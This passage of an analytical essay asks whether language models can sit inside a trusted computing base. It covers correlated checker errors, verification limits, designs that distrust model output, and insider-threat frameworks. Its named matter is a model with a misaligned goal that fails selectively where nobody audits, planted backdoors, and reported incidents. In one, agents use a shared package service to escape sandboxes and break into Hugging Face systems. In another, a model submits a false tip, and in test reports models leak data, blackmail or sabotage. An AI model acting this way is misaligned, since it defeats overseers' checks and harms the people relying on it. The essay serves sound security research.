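If a component fails equally often, on 100 of the million decisions, but always on large ones, its failures cost $10 million, about 9,000 times as much. This is selective failure, which means misbehaviour concentrated on the cases where it does the most damage or where people are least likely to notice it.

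Both components have an error rate of 0.01%, so a company that measured only the rate could not tell them apart. Random sampling would not help much either. An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding no errors, whichever component made them. The auditor would have to check about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Checking the 100 large payments would be far better because it would expose every selective failure, unless the component is a model that starts behaving correctly wherever the company audits it.

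The comparison is a little unfair to the view, because bugs don't necessarily cause failures at random. A program that stores amounts in too small a field could fail only on large payments, and that would also cost $10 million. An attacker who finds a rare bug will also use it on the large payments. So a careful designer had reason to worry about selective failure before language models. A misaligned goal adds a way for failures to concentrate in the worst cases when every supplier is honest and nobody has attacked the system. How much this matters depends on how likely such a goal is.

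### Two checkers that fail together

Companies often deal with an unreliable checker by adding a second one. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same decision with probability p². For p = 0.0001, that is one decision in 100 million. But if the two checkers are copies of a model with a misaligned goal, they may fail on the same decisions. The probability that both fail is then close to p, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

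Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Joint failures per million decisions, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checkers' errors makes joint failures about a thousand times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. So a designer who relies on two checkers needs to know how much their errors overlap, and a shared goal is only one possible cause of overlap.

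The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and did not let them discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

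Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two ways this can happen. All the common faults in the early analysis turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers.

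Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarises: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

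average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the result is p², as in the simple theory. Joint failures are more common when the difficulty varies, even though the programmers never spoke to each other.

The same equation applies when the checkers share a goal. Suppose θ is 1 on the 100 large payments and 0 on all the others. Then θ and θ² both average 0.0001, so the second checker never catches anything the first one missed. Selective failure is closely connected to common-mode failure, in which several components fail together for a shared reason. The more tightly the failures of similar components cluster on particular cases, the less a second component helps.

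In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They got 48 working programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. More than one program failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

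Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for individual programs to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. But more than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which other programs could easily outvote. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, presumably because at least two of their three members had made the same mistake about circles.

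Language models that check other models' work also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. They used a standard formula to convert n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten small open-weight judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

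Other experiments have had similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

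None of this is evidence that the models share a goal. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the overlap, and hard questions or similar training data could explain it, much as hard geometry explained the students' errors. But the overlap means that buying checkers from different companies is not enough to make them independent. A company also cannot find every shared error by comparing its checkers with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all of them share.

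Testing is not a practical way to establish independence either, if the claimed failure rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that two checkers fail together less than once in 100 million decisions, a company would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates in software that lives depend on. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

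### The number of traitors

These results also matter for Byzantine fault tolerance. The formula n ≥ 3f + 1 lets a traitor do anything, but the designer must assume a limit on the number of traitors. That is reasonable if processors fail independently, but Schneider points out that an attack that works on one copy of a program will probably work on the others. Extra copies also give an attacker more places to steal secrets from. Schneider concluded that straightforward copying helps a system survive faults but not attacks.

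The limit causes trouble even without an outside attacker. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies people who back up their files on each other's computers. Every member could benefit by storing less for the others than the rules require, so it makes no sense to assume that at most a third of them will cheat. Aiyer and colleagues treated self-interest as a separate kind of behaviour and designed the rules so that members gain nothing by cheating. Their backup service could tolerate any number of self-interested members, as long as fewer than a third behaved arbitrarily.

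This result is awkward for the view, because the designers got a stronger guarantee by taking account of what the members wanted, which they knew or assumed they knew. A member who pursued some unknown aim, or who conspired with others, was still classed as Byzantine. A model with a misaligned goal would belong in that class too, since its developers would not know what the goal was. If a company runs ten copies of that model and all ten act on the goal, adding more copies will never bring the share of traitors below a third.

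### What hard limits cover

The view holds for hard limits, which are restrictions that another part of the system always enforces and that the component cannot change. Suppose the bank refuses any payment above $1,000 unless a person has checked and signed it. In the example with a million decisions, the component could then lose at most $999,900 on its own, even if it got every small payment wrong. Without the limit, it could lose almost $11 million. Neither maximum depends on the error rate or the reason for the errors.

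But a limit needs an exact rule, which is often hard to write for an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, who tells an agent to post a comment on an issue saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers. Even perfect permissions would not ensure that the summary is accurate.

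A defender of the view could answer that a design is not sound if it relies on the model for an accurate summary. The view would then be true almost by definition, but it would apply to very few of the systems that companies want to build. People use language models for work that they cannot reduce to exact rules, so they still rely on the model's judgement within the limits they set. They usually justify this with a measured failure rate, a second checker or a random sample. Each justification depends on how failures are distributed, so it matters whether the model might have a misaligned goal.

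Designers can guard against a bad trusted model without knowing whether it has a goal of its own. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so a single bad program could stop trains but could not let them proceed. The design still fails if both programs are wrong in the same way, which is a reason to choose checkers that are as different as possible.

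Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07. On the same test questions, adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better on their own, at 93.3%. The payment company could go further and use as its second checker a short conventional program that compares the amount, currency and order number. The program may have bugs, but it does not share the model's training, and one person can read all of it in an afternoon.

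## The view that possible goals of its own rule a model out

Nobody can read a language model the way one person can read a short payment checker, and some people conclude that a model should never join the trusted computing base, however well it does in tests. Security papers tend to state only parts of the argument. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A component belongs inside a trust boundary only if somebody has shown that it is free of hostile behaviour.
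2. Showing this means either vetting the people who wrote the component or verifying its code.
3. Neither is available for a large language model.
4. So no large language model belongs inside a trust boundary.

The argument requires only that a model could have a misaligned goal and that there is no way to rule this out, not that any model has one.

### Vetting and a goal that nobody wrote

A background check helps an employer judge what a person is likely to do on purpose. The DoD Computer Security Center relied on this when it presumed that cleared developers had not planted malicious logic. If the developers were loyal and nobody else could change the program, nobody would have planted any.

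A model can also acquire a goal of its own in training without anyone intending it. Suppose everyone at the model's developer has the highest clearance and sincerely wants the company to pay only for goods it received. Their scoring of the model's outputs during training could still produce a model that approves any payment nobody is likely to check. Investigators could interview every employee and find nothing, because no employee did anything disloyal. Configuration control can show that nobody has altered the weights since training ended, but the goal would already be in them by then.

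Vetting people still helps against trap doors in a model, though less than it does for ordinary software. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider can plant one by publishing poisoned text on websites that developers often copy for training, and that a few documents may be enough. The people to vet would then include anyone who can post on those sites.

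### What people can prove about large networks

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, and they hold a yearly competition to see how much they can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Large language models have billions of parameters, and they are built on transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The contest's dedicated transformer benchmark used two image classifiers with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which its proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow.

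The properties are modest too. For those two transformers, a tool had to prove that a picture keeps its label when no colour value changes by more than 1/255. Engineers can state that property exactly, but nobody has an exact statement of "has no hostile goal", and a faster prover would not provide one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the same difficulty about models that decide which actions to permit: no formal specification lists what such a model should allow after each possible history, so there is nothing to verify it against.

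*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about full-sized language models by limiting the question to how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular prompt. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Unexplored branches can only increase that total, so it is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

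A company can use a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer only to show that a model is unsafe. To show that it is safe, the company needs an upper bound, which it has to get by sampling. If 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the standard formula gives 99% confidence that the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt is below about 0.5%. The company has to repeat the sampling for each new prompt.

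Defenders have better prospects against some planted backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who installs a trigger only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, because the defender's copy can learn the rule through the same training as the original model. But the defender has to obtain the examples first, and the result does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. It is also hard to see how to apply the result to a misaligned goal, since no attacker created labelled examples for it.

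The premise that nobody can verify a large model is true today, at least for properties as broad as the absence of a hostile goal, but that could change. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies no test can separate permitted from forbidden outputs exactly, if the model can produce any possible text. It adds that this leaves room for proofs about particular systems. Similarly, no procedure can check every possible program, yet engineers have verified some individual programs.

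### Recent designs that distrust model output

Many security researchers already build systems as if the conclusion were correct. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats everything a model writes "as data, never as authorization". A model can request a payment, but only signed records that the model cannot alter can authorise it. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model fills gaps in a program and a compiler checks each piece before it runs, so its guarantees hold "against any model, honest or not".

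*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for a cloud model that is misaligned or malicious. The model can call tools only through short programs it writes in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could pass classified text to a file or the network without permission. Such a model could write code to leak a classified contract, but that code would never run.

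*Agent libOS* (2026) does not trust model output to enforce policy either. *Right to History* (2026) comes closest to the argument for exclusion, because one reason it gives for distrusting agents is that nobody can formally verify them.

| Design | Outside the trusted base | Inside the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | Model output, documents, messages from other agents | Identity provider, policy service, gateway, approval service, audit store |
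| *LACUNA* | The model and every piece of code it writes | Compiler, runtime, host program |
| Odersky and colleagues | The cloud model and the code it submits | Compiler, library, runtime, an optional local language model |
| *Agent libOS* | Model output, generated code, file contents | Python interpreter, operating system, the person who approves actions |
| *Right to History* | AI agents, external tools, the network | Its own core program, the hardware |

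These designs show that keeping a model out of the trusted components is practical when someone can state the policy as an exact rule. They are weaker evidence for the argument that a model's possible goals rule it out, because someone who thought intent made no difference would build much the same thing. Their designers mostly worry about mistakes and hijacking. *LACUNA* names model error as its main concern, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment.

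Not every design keeps models out completely. Odersky and colleagues trust the optional local model with classified text. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes two classifiers built on language models in its trusted base, where they affect what an agent may read and do. It lists this as a limitation and calls for either relying less on the classifiers or proving that its other layers are enough without them.

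Putting a model outside the boundary also means the boundary has to withstand it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could all reach a service that supplied software packages. They used it to communicate between sandboxes and send requests to the outside world, and went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. The isolation depended on the package service, so that service was part of the trusted computing base.

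### Untrusted output from trusted weights

*SoK* calls the model an untrusted code generator but lists its weights in the trusted computing base. These are compatible, because a system can depend on nobody tampering with the weights and still check everything the model produces. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) state this distinction in *Secure-CUA*, where they assume that attackers cannot alter the model's parameters but add that this does not mean the model makes correct decisions.

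Still, a designer who lists the weights as trusted is usually admitting that some policy depends on how the model behaves. If other components stopped every forbidden action, an attacker could replace the weights without breaking the policy.

Secure-CUA, for example, operates ordinary applications by clicking and typing. At each step, the model writes a short program before it sees any text from strangers, so a customer review can supply a value to the program but cannot rewrite it. The system completed 53.6% of its test tasks, slightly fewer than the 55.1% completed by an unprotected agent. This design defends against hijacking, but a model with a misaligned goal could write a program that served that goal from the start. An attacker who replaced the model's weights could also make it write programs that served the attacker's goal.

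### The objection that the argument proves too much

Companies rely on accountants who might be thieves, compilers that might contain trap doors, and operating-system kernels too large for anyone to have proved harmless. If they could trust only components that were beyond doubt free of hostile behaviour, they could not do routine business. The designs in the table could not meet that standard either. *Agent libOS* trusts a Python interpreter and a human approver, and *Right to History* leaves the machine-checked proof of its core program to future work.

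*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) discusses a philosophical version of this complaint, which is that people who demand full transparency from AI systems seem to hold them to a higher standard than human decision makers, whose reasoning is also partly hidden.

Classic security never set the standard so high. The Defense Department accepted a presumption about developers and reserved formal verification for its highest class of system. So the opening premise has to be weaker. It might require only reasonable evidence that a component is not hostile. This is much more plausible, but it no longer excludes models automatically. Someone who wants to exclude them has to show that the evidence that a model is not hostile is worse than the evidence for an accountant or a compiler. There are at least three ways to argue this.

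**Authors can be held to account.** An accountant who steals may go to prison, and a company that sells a compiler with a trap door can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so both have reasons to behave. Nobody can threaten a model in quite this way, but the company that trained it also has a reputation to protect and can be sued.

Accountability works less well for a goal that nobody wrote. It gives the developer a reason to test carefully, but it can't deter anyone from planting the goal, because nobody planned to. It is also hard to enforce. Zingg and colleagues note that even when someone finds a backdoor in a model, it is difficult to prove that the developer put it there, because another party could have poisoned the data first. Developers can sometimes plausibly deny planting ordinary trap doors too, so the difference is one of degree.

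A more serious difference is that code can be inspected. Anyone can read open-source software, rebuild the program and compare the result with the published version bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues explain why this fails for language models even when a developer publishes everything. Readers cannot clearly connect the weights to the model's behaviour. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, so a customer cannot check the published ones by retraining, and few customers could afford to try. Methods for verifying a training run have worked on models with about a billion parameters, but they are not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

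Models are also harder to repair than code. A programmer can often fix a flaw in code by changing a few lines, but light retraining to remove a model's bad behaviour sometimes only makes that behaviour harder to detect.

But reading code has never provided as much assurance as this suggests, since a subverted compiler can add a trap door that doesn't appear in the source. A company also can't check an accountant's goals by reading them as it would read code. The reply therefore explains why a company might trust a compiler more than a model, but not why it should trust a person more than a model.

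It also isn't a reason to reject code that a model has written. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months using Claude Code to create the tool that came second in the verification contest. People can read and test that tool like any other program, whatever they think of the model that helped write it.

Different suppliers rarely share an aim, so a dishonest accountant and a dishonest compiler writer would have to find each other and agree on a plan to work together. Two copies of a model with a misaligned goal would not need to, and perhaps neither would two closely related models. Some models are more closely related than their names suggest. For example, Zingg and colleagues list BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, as a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 2. Developers also often train models on text that other companies' models wrote.

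It is much less clear whether unrelated models would share a goal. Hossain and colleagues found that their errors overlap, but that doesn't show that they share a goal. In any case, this reply is about combinations of models, so it gives no reason to exclude a single model that works alongside a clerk and a conventional program.

The replies show that a company has weaker grounds for trusting a model than for trusting a compiler it can inspect or an employee it can prosecute. That justifies more caution, but justifying exclusion would also require showing that the remaining risk is too large, which depends on the job.

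### What "alone" means

People sometimes say that the possibility of a misaligned goal is enough to rule a model out. Read strictly, this means that nothing else matters, including how likely the goal is, how much money is at stake and what else would catch a bad payment. People rarely treat other risks this way. Any accountant might steal, but companies still hire accountants and protect themselves with audits, insurance and a second signature.

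The claim is more reasonable if "alone" describes how the model works, meaning that a model that might have a misaligned goal should not guard anything valuable alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly holds that security must not depend solely on the model, though it accepts that a well-behaved model makes the other defences' job easier.

The strict reading ignores probability, and the payment example shows how much probability matters. There, random errors cost about $1,100 on average and selective failures cost $10 million. Let q be the probability that the model has a goal that leads it to fail selectively. Then

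expected loss = (1 − q) × $1,100 + q × $10,000,000

| Probability of the goal (q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 9,000 | $2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $101,000 |

The expected loss doubles when q is about 1 in 9,000, because $1,100 is roughly one nine-thousandth of $10 million. Above that point, the possible goal contributes more to the expected loss than all the ordinary errors do. Most people would round 1 in 9,000 down to zero. A company that does so and justifies relying on the model by its error rate alone may be leaving out most of the risk.

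However, the model can be worth using even if it doubles the expected loss. The extra $1,100 is small for a system that handles almost $11 million. If the model saved the company $50,000 compared with employing clerks, it would be worth using until q reached about 1 in 200. A clerk could also divert the large payments, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would add $10,000 to the expected loss. The company therefore has to start considering the model's goals when q reaches 1 in 9,000, but the value of q at which it should reject the model could be much higher.

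### When nobody can estimate the probability

Probably no one can tell which side of these thresholds a given model falls on. An insurer can estimate how often accountants steal because there have been many accountants. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 9,000 training runs produce a misaligned goal, researchers would need about 27,000 independently trained models with no misaligned goals among them, and a reliable way to recognise such a goal. Whether tests can do that is a separate dispute. Without such data, one careful person might estimate 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, which give expected losses of $11,100 and $1,200.

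Because of this uncertainty, the company cannot claim that the risk is negligible, so a low error rate is not enough to justify admitting the model. But someone who wants to exclude the model cannot claim that the risk is above 1 in 200 either. The calculation does not settle whether to admit the model, and the company needs a way to decide that does not depend on q.

A designer could apply a worst-case rule, comparing the worst outcome of each arrangement and choosing the least bad. By itself, this rule does not help to choose between a clerk and a model, because either one, if corrupt and in sole control, could lose nearly $11 million. The rule becomes useful only once the designer decides how many components might be bad at the same time, much as the formula for Byzantine generals needs a limit on the number of traitors.

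Suppose the company plans for one bad component and requires both the model and a person to approve every payment above $1,000. This stops a corrupt clerk from sending a large payment and caps the losses the model can cause alone at $999,900. It also removes most of the advantage of selective failure. Every payment the model can still approve alone is worth $1, so 100 wrong decisions cost $100 whether they are random or chosen. To do more damage, the model would have to fail more often, and the higher error rate would make it more likely to be caught.

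A worst-case rule is the better choice when the worst outcome would be ruinous and is easy to avoid. If the company has $2 million in reserves, a $10 million loss would destroy it, and good results in other years could not make up for that. Having a person check 100 large payments might take a day or two. It would be foolish to skip the check because of a probability that nobody can estimate. Where an exact rule exists, exclusion can also have little effect on how well agents work. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance when agents had to write code that the compiler would accept.

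The same rule works badly for the small payments. If a manual check costs more than a dollar, the company would spend more than $999,900 on checking to protect $999,900. It would do better to let the model approve these payments and accept that the model might, for whatever reason, get some of them wrong.

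## The view that a model should be treated as an insider with revocable access

Some people in security and government think companies should treat a language model as an insider, meaning someone or something that could knowingly or unknowingly cause harm through its authorised access. The company would give the model limited powers, record how it used them, and take them away if something looked wrong, much as an employer does with a clerk. The model could then work inside the trust boundary, but only in the jobs the company chose.

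### How organisations handle trusted people

Employers check an applicant's identity, work history and criminal record before granting any access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call these checks "pre-trust" measures, and call the controls on people who already have access "in-trust" measures. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They admit that many practices in this field have little empirical evidence behind them, which is a reason to be careful about applying those practices to AI models.

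Someone who passes the screening should still get only the access the job requires. A clerk who pays suppliers has no reason to read the payroll. In practice access tends to pile up, because people move to new roles and nobody cancels their old permissions.

Companies also divide sensitive work between people, which accountants call separation of duties. David Clark and David Wilson made this a principle of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about secrecy, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. They proposed letting staff change the accounts only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. But consistent books can still be false, for example if a clerk records a delivery that never arrived. So Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to carry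 out each part of a transaction, so that a thief would need accomplices to get paid for imaginary goods. For the same reason, whoever writes or certifies one of the approved programs should not be able to run it on the real accounts.

Accomplices can defeat this arrangement, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random to make collusion harder. Suppose two of a company's 20 clerks are accomplices. If the company picks a random pair of clerks to handle a payment, the chance that it picks those two is 1 in 190, because there are 190 possible pairs.

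Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single decision, such as a large bank transfer. The company also records who did what and stores the records where those people can't alter them.

When somebody leaves or comes under suspicion, the company withdraws their access. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends handling involuntary departures. CISA advises managers to coordinate with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to the risk, recover equipment, and let the person back in only with an escort. Speed matters because organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, according to research CISA cites.

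### Harm done "wittingly or unwittingly"

None of these measures requires the employer to know why someone might do harm, and neither do official American definitions of insider threat. *Insider threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* uses the same phrase and includes negligence. The definitions cover both an official who leaks a file on purpose and one who sends it to the wrong address by mistake.

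Britain did not adopt this position until 2023. Martin and Mercer explain that the government's authority on personnel security had defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, their access for unauthorised purposes. That year it changed the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. Martin and Mercer prefer a narrower definition, a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and think it works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

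But insider programmes are more concerned with people's minds than the definitions suggest. US agencies that handle classified information must run such a programme, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) has chapters on training staff, controlling access and monitoring network activity. ODNI's *Full Operating Capability*, a one-page description of a mature programme, calls the work "a human-centric endeavor". The aim is to offer employees help before a crisis, so that they can stay in their jobs.

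### What vetting missed in the Hanssen case

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976, after a background investigation that gave no sign he was likely to become a spy. In November 1979 he began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence. He continued spying, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed by their own side. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the report on the case by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, called him the most damaging spy in FBI history.

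The inspectors thought the personality flaws Hanssen brought with him probably mattered more than anything that happened to him at the FBI. So the flaws were already present when he applied, but the application process did not reveal them.

The FBI checked Hanssen's background again only once, in 1996. The investigators mostly interviewed references he had supplied and did not interview him. They still found warning signs, which nobody resolved. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked about his finances, and he felt safe putting thousands of dollars of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from headquarters.

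Better vetting would have helped, but so would almost any other control. Early in his career, Hanssen spent hours in an unmonitored room reading Soviet espionage files he had no need to see. Later he searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer.

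The signs in this story look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2022 Insider Threat* (2022), a training handout for US defence staff, cites a report in which 80% of known American spies had shown behaviour that raised security concerns. But plenty of loyal people behave oddly too. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and 5% of the loyal ones behave in a way that would worry a security officer. That makes about 500 loyal suspects, and given the 80% figure, any one suspect has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being the spy. The FBI's leaders rejected random polygraph tests in the 1990s largely because of a similar worry about false positives. An agency can't dismiss 500 people to get rid of one, so it needs controls that also work on people it has no reason to suspect.

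### The case for extending this to models

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this view to the US government in June 2026. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

Models increasingly have the kind of access insiders have. The Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. As evidence that models can take damaging actions, Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail or sabotaged work. They accept that a model that does these things in an artificial test won't necessarily do them in real use.

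They recommend at least three measures. Agencies should test each model adversarially under the conditions of its particular job. They should monitor it for as long as they use it, and block harmful actions promptly. They should also have controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. An agency should also define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and have procedures for containing the model, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. Approval at the time of purchase would not be enough. The FBI made roughly that mistake with Hanssen when it relied on his 1976 screening for twenty years.

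Pistillo and colleagues also point to a gap in the rules, most of which define an insider as a person. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider guide did not close this gap. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new material covers AI that people use to deceive employees, but not the risk from AI systems themselves. Security Today adds that the guide warns about staff who poison training data or alter a model's parameters, but the insider in those cases is still a person.

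Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap could make models riskier than human staff, but this is less convincing because insider programmes are only one source of controls. Software on classified networks also has to pass security reviews, and in April 2026 the NSA joined Australian and other agencies in publishing guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (NSA, 2026).

Martin and Mercer offer a way to describe both kinds of insider. They take six variables from known human cases and argue that all six make sense for AI. Here they are for Hanssen, and for a payment model that tends to approve any invoice nobody is likely to check:

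| Variable | Hanssen | The payment model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Knew that what he did was illegal | Disputed |
| External influence | Volunteered, then took money from Moscow | None, unless an outsider hijacks it |
| Covertness | False name, secret drop sites, cover stories | Wrong approvals fall where nobody looks |
| Timing | Began three years after joining | Acquired the tendency in training, before it "joined" |
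| Access | Far more than his work required | Whatever the company grants |
| Competence | Good with computers, poor with people | Reads every invoice, at any hour |

They also borrow four dimensions of trustworthiness from research on people: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply to AI reasonably well, but that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut, because training data and instructions shape what a model does. This makes the framework harder to use on a misaligned goal. The payment model could be highly competent and very consistent, and most of its paperwork would be honest, but its fault lies in its intentions, the dimension that applies least well to AI.

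### Nadella's version

The best-known statement of this view is Satya Nadella's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Nadella runs Microsoft, which sells both AI models and the software companies use to control access. The essay appeared on 10 October, after a spate of incidents with Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. In one incident, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder investigation.

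Nadella argues that a model's failures are hard to explain because nobody can trace its behaviour to particular training data or weights, whereas engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a particular path through the code. He adds that a supplier's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility. He concludes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He recommends treating models as insider risks, even though they are not necessarily malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

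This means that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. Nadella traces the idea to the 1970s, and it matches Anderson's requirement for a tamper-proof monitor. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should verify its own work. Every significant action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies can use models to check each other, but Nadella warns that one opaque model watching another is still a black box.

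Nadella's advice treats a model as an insider but also tells companies to assume that it is compromised and contain it from the start, and these two ideas are in tension. Employers don't assume that their accountants are compromised. A company that believed its accountant was stealing would find another accountant rather than restrict the current one's permissions. So Nadella applies the controls that companies use for insiders without the trust that makes someone an insider. This is close to the designs that keep a model out of the trusted computing base.

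Pistillo and colleagues are closer to ordinary personnel practice, because they expect some models to hold authority comparable to that of cleared staff. In the payment office, if the company followed Nadella strictly, something other than the model would have to check every payment against the order and the delivery. Under the Apollo approach, a model that had passed its tests might approve small payments alone for as long as its record stayed good.

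### "Functionally indistinguishable"

Pistillo and colleagues write that the insider risk models pose is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. Martin and Mercer are much more doubtful that models intend anything. They wrote in early 2025 that language models are "bullshitters rather than outright liars", because a model neither knows nor cares whether its statements are true.

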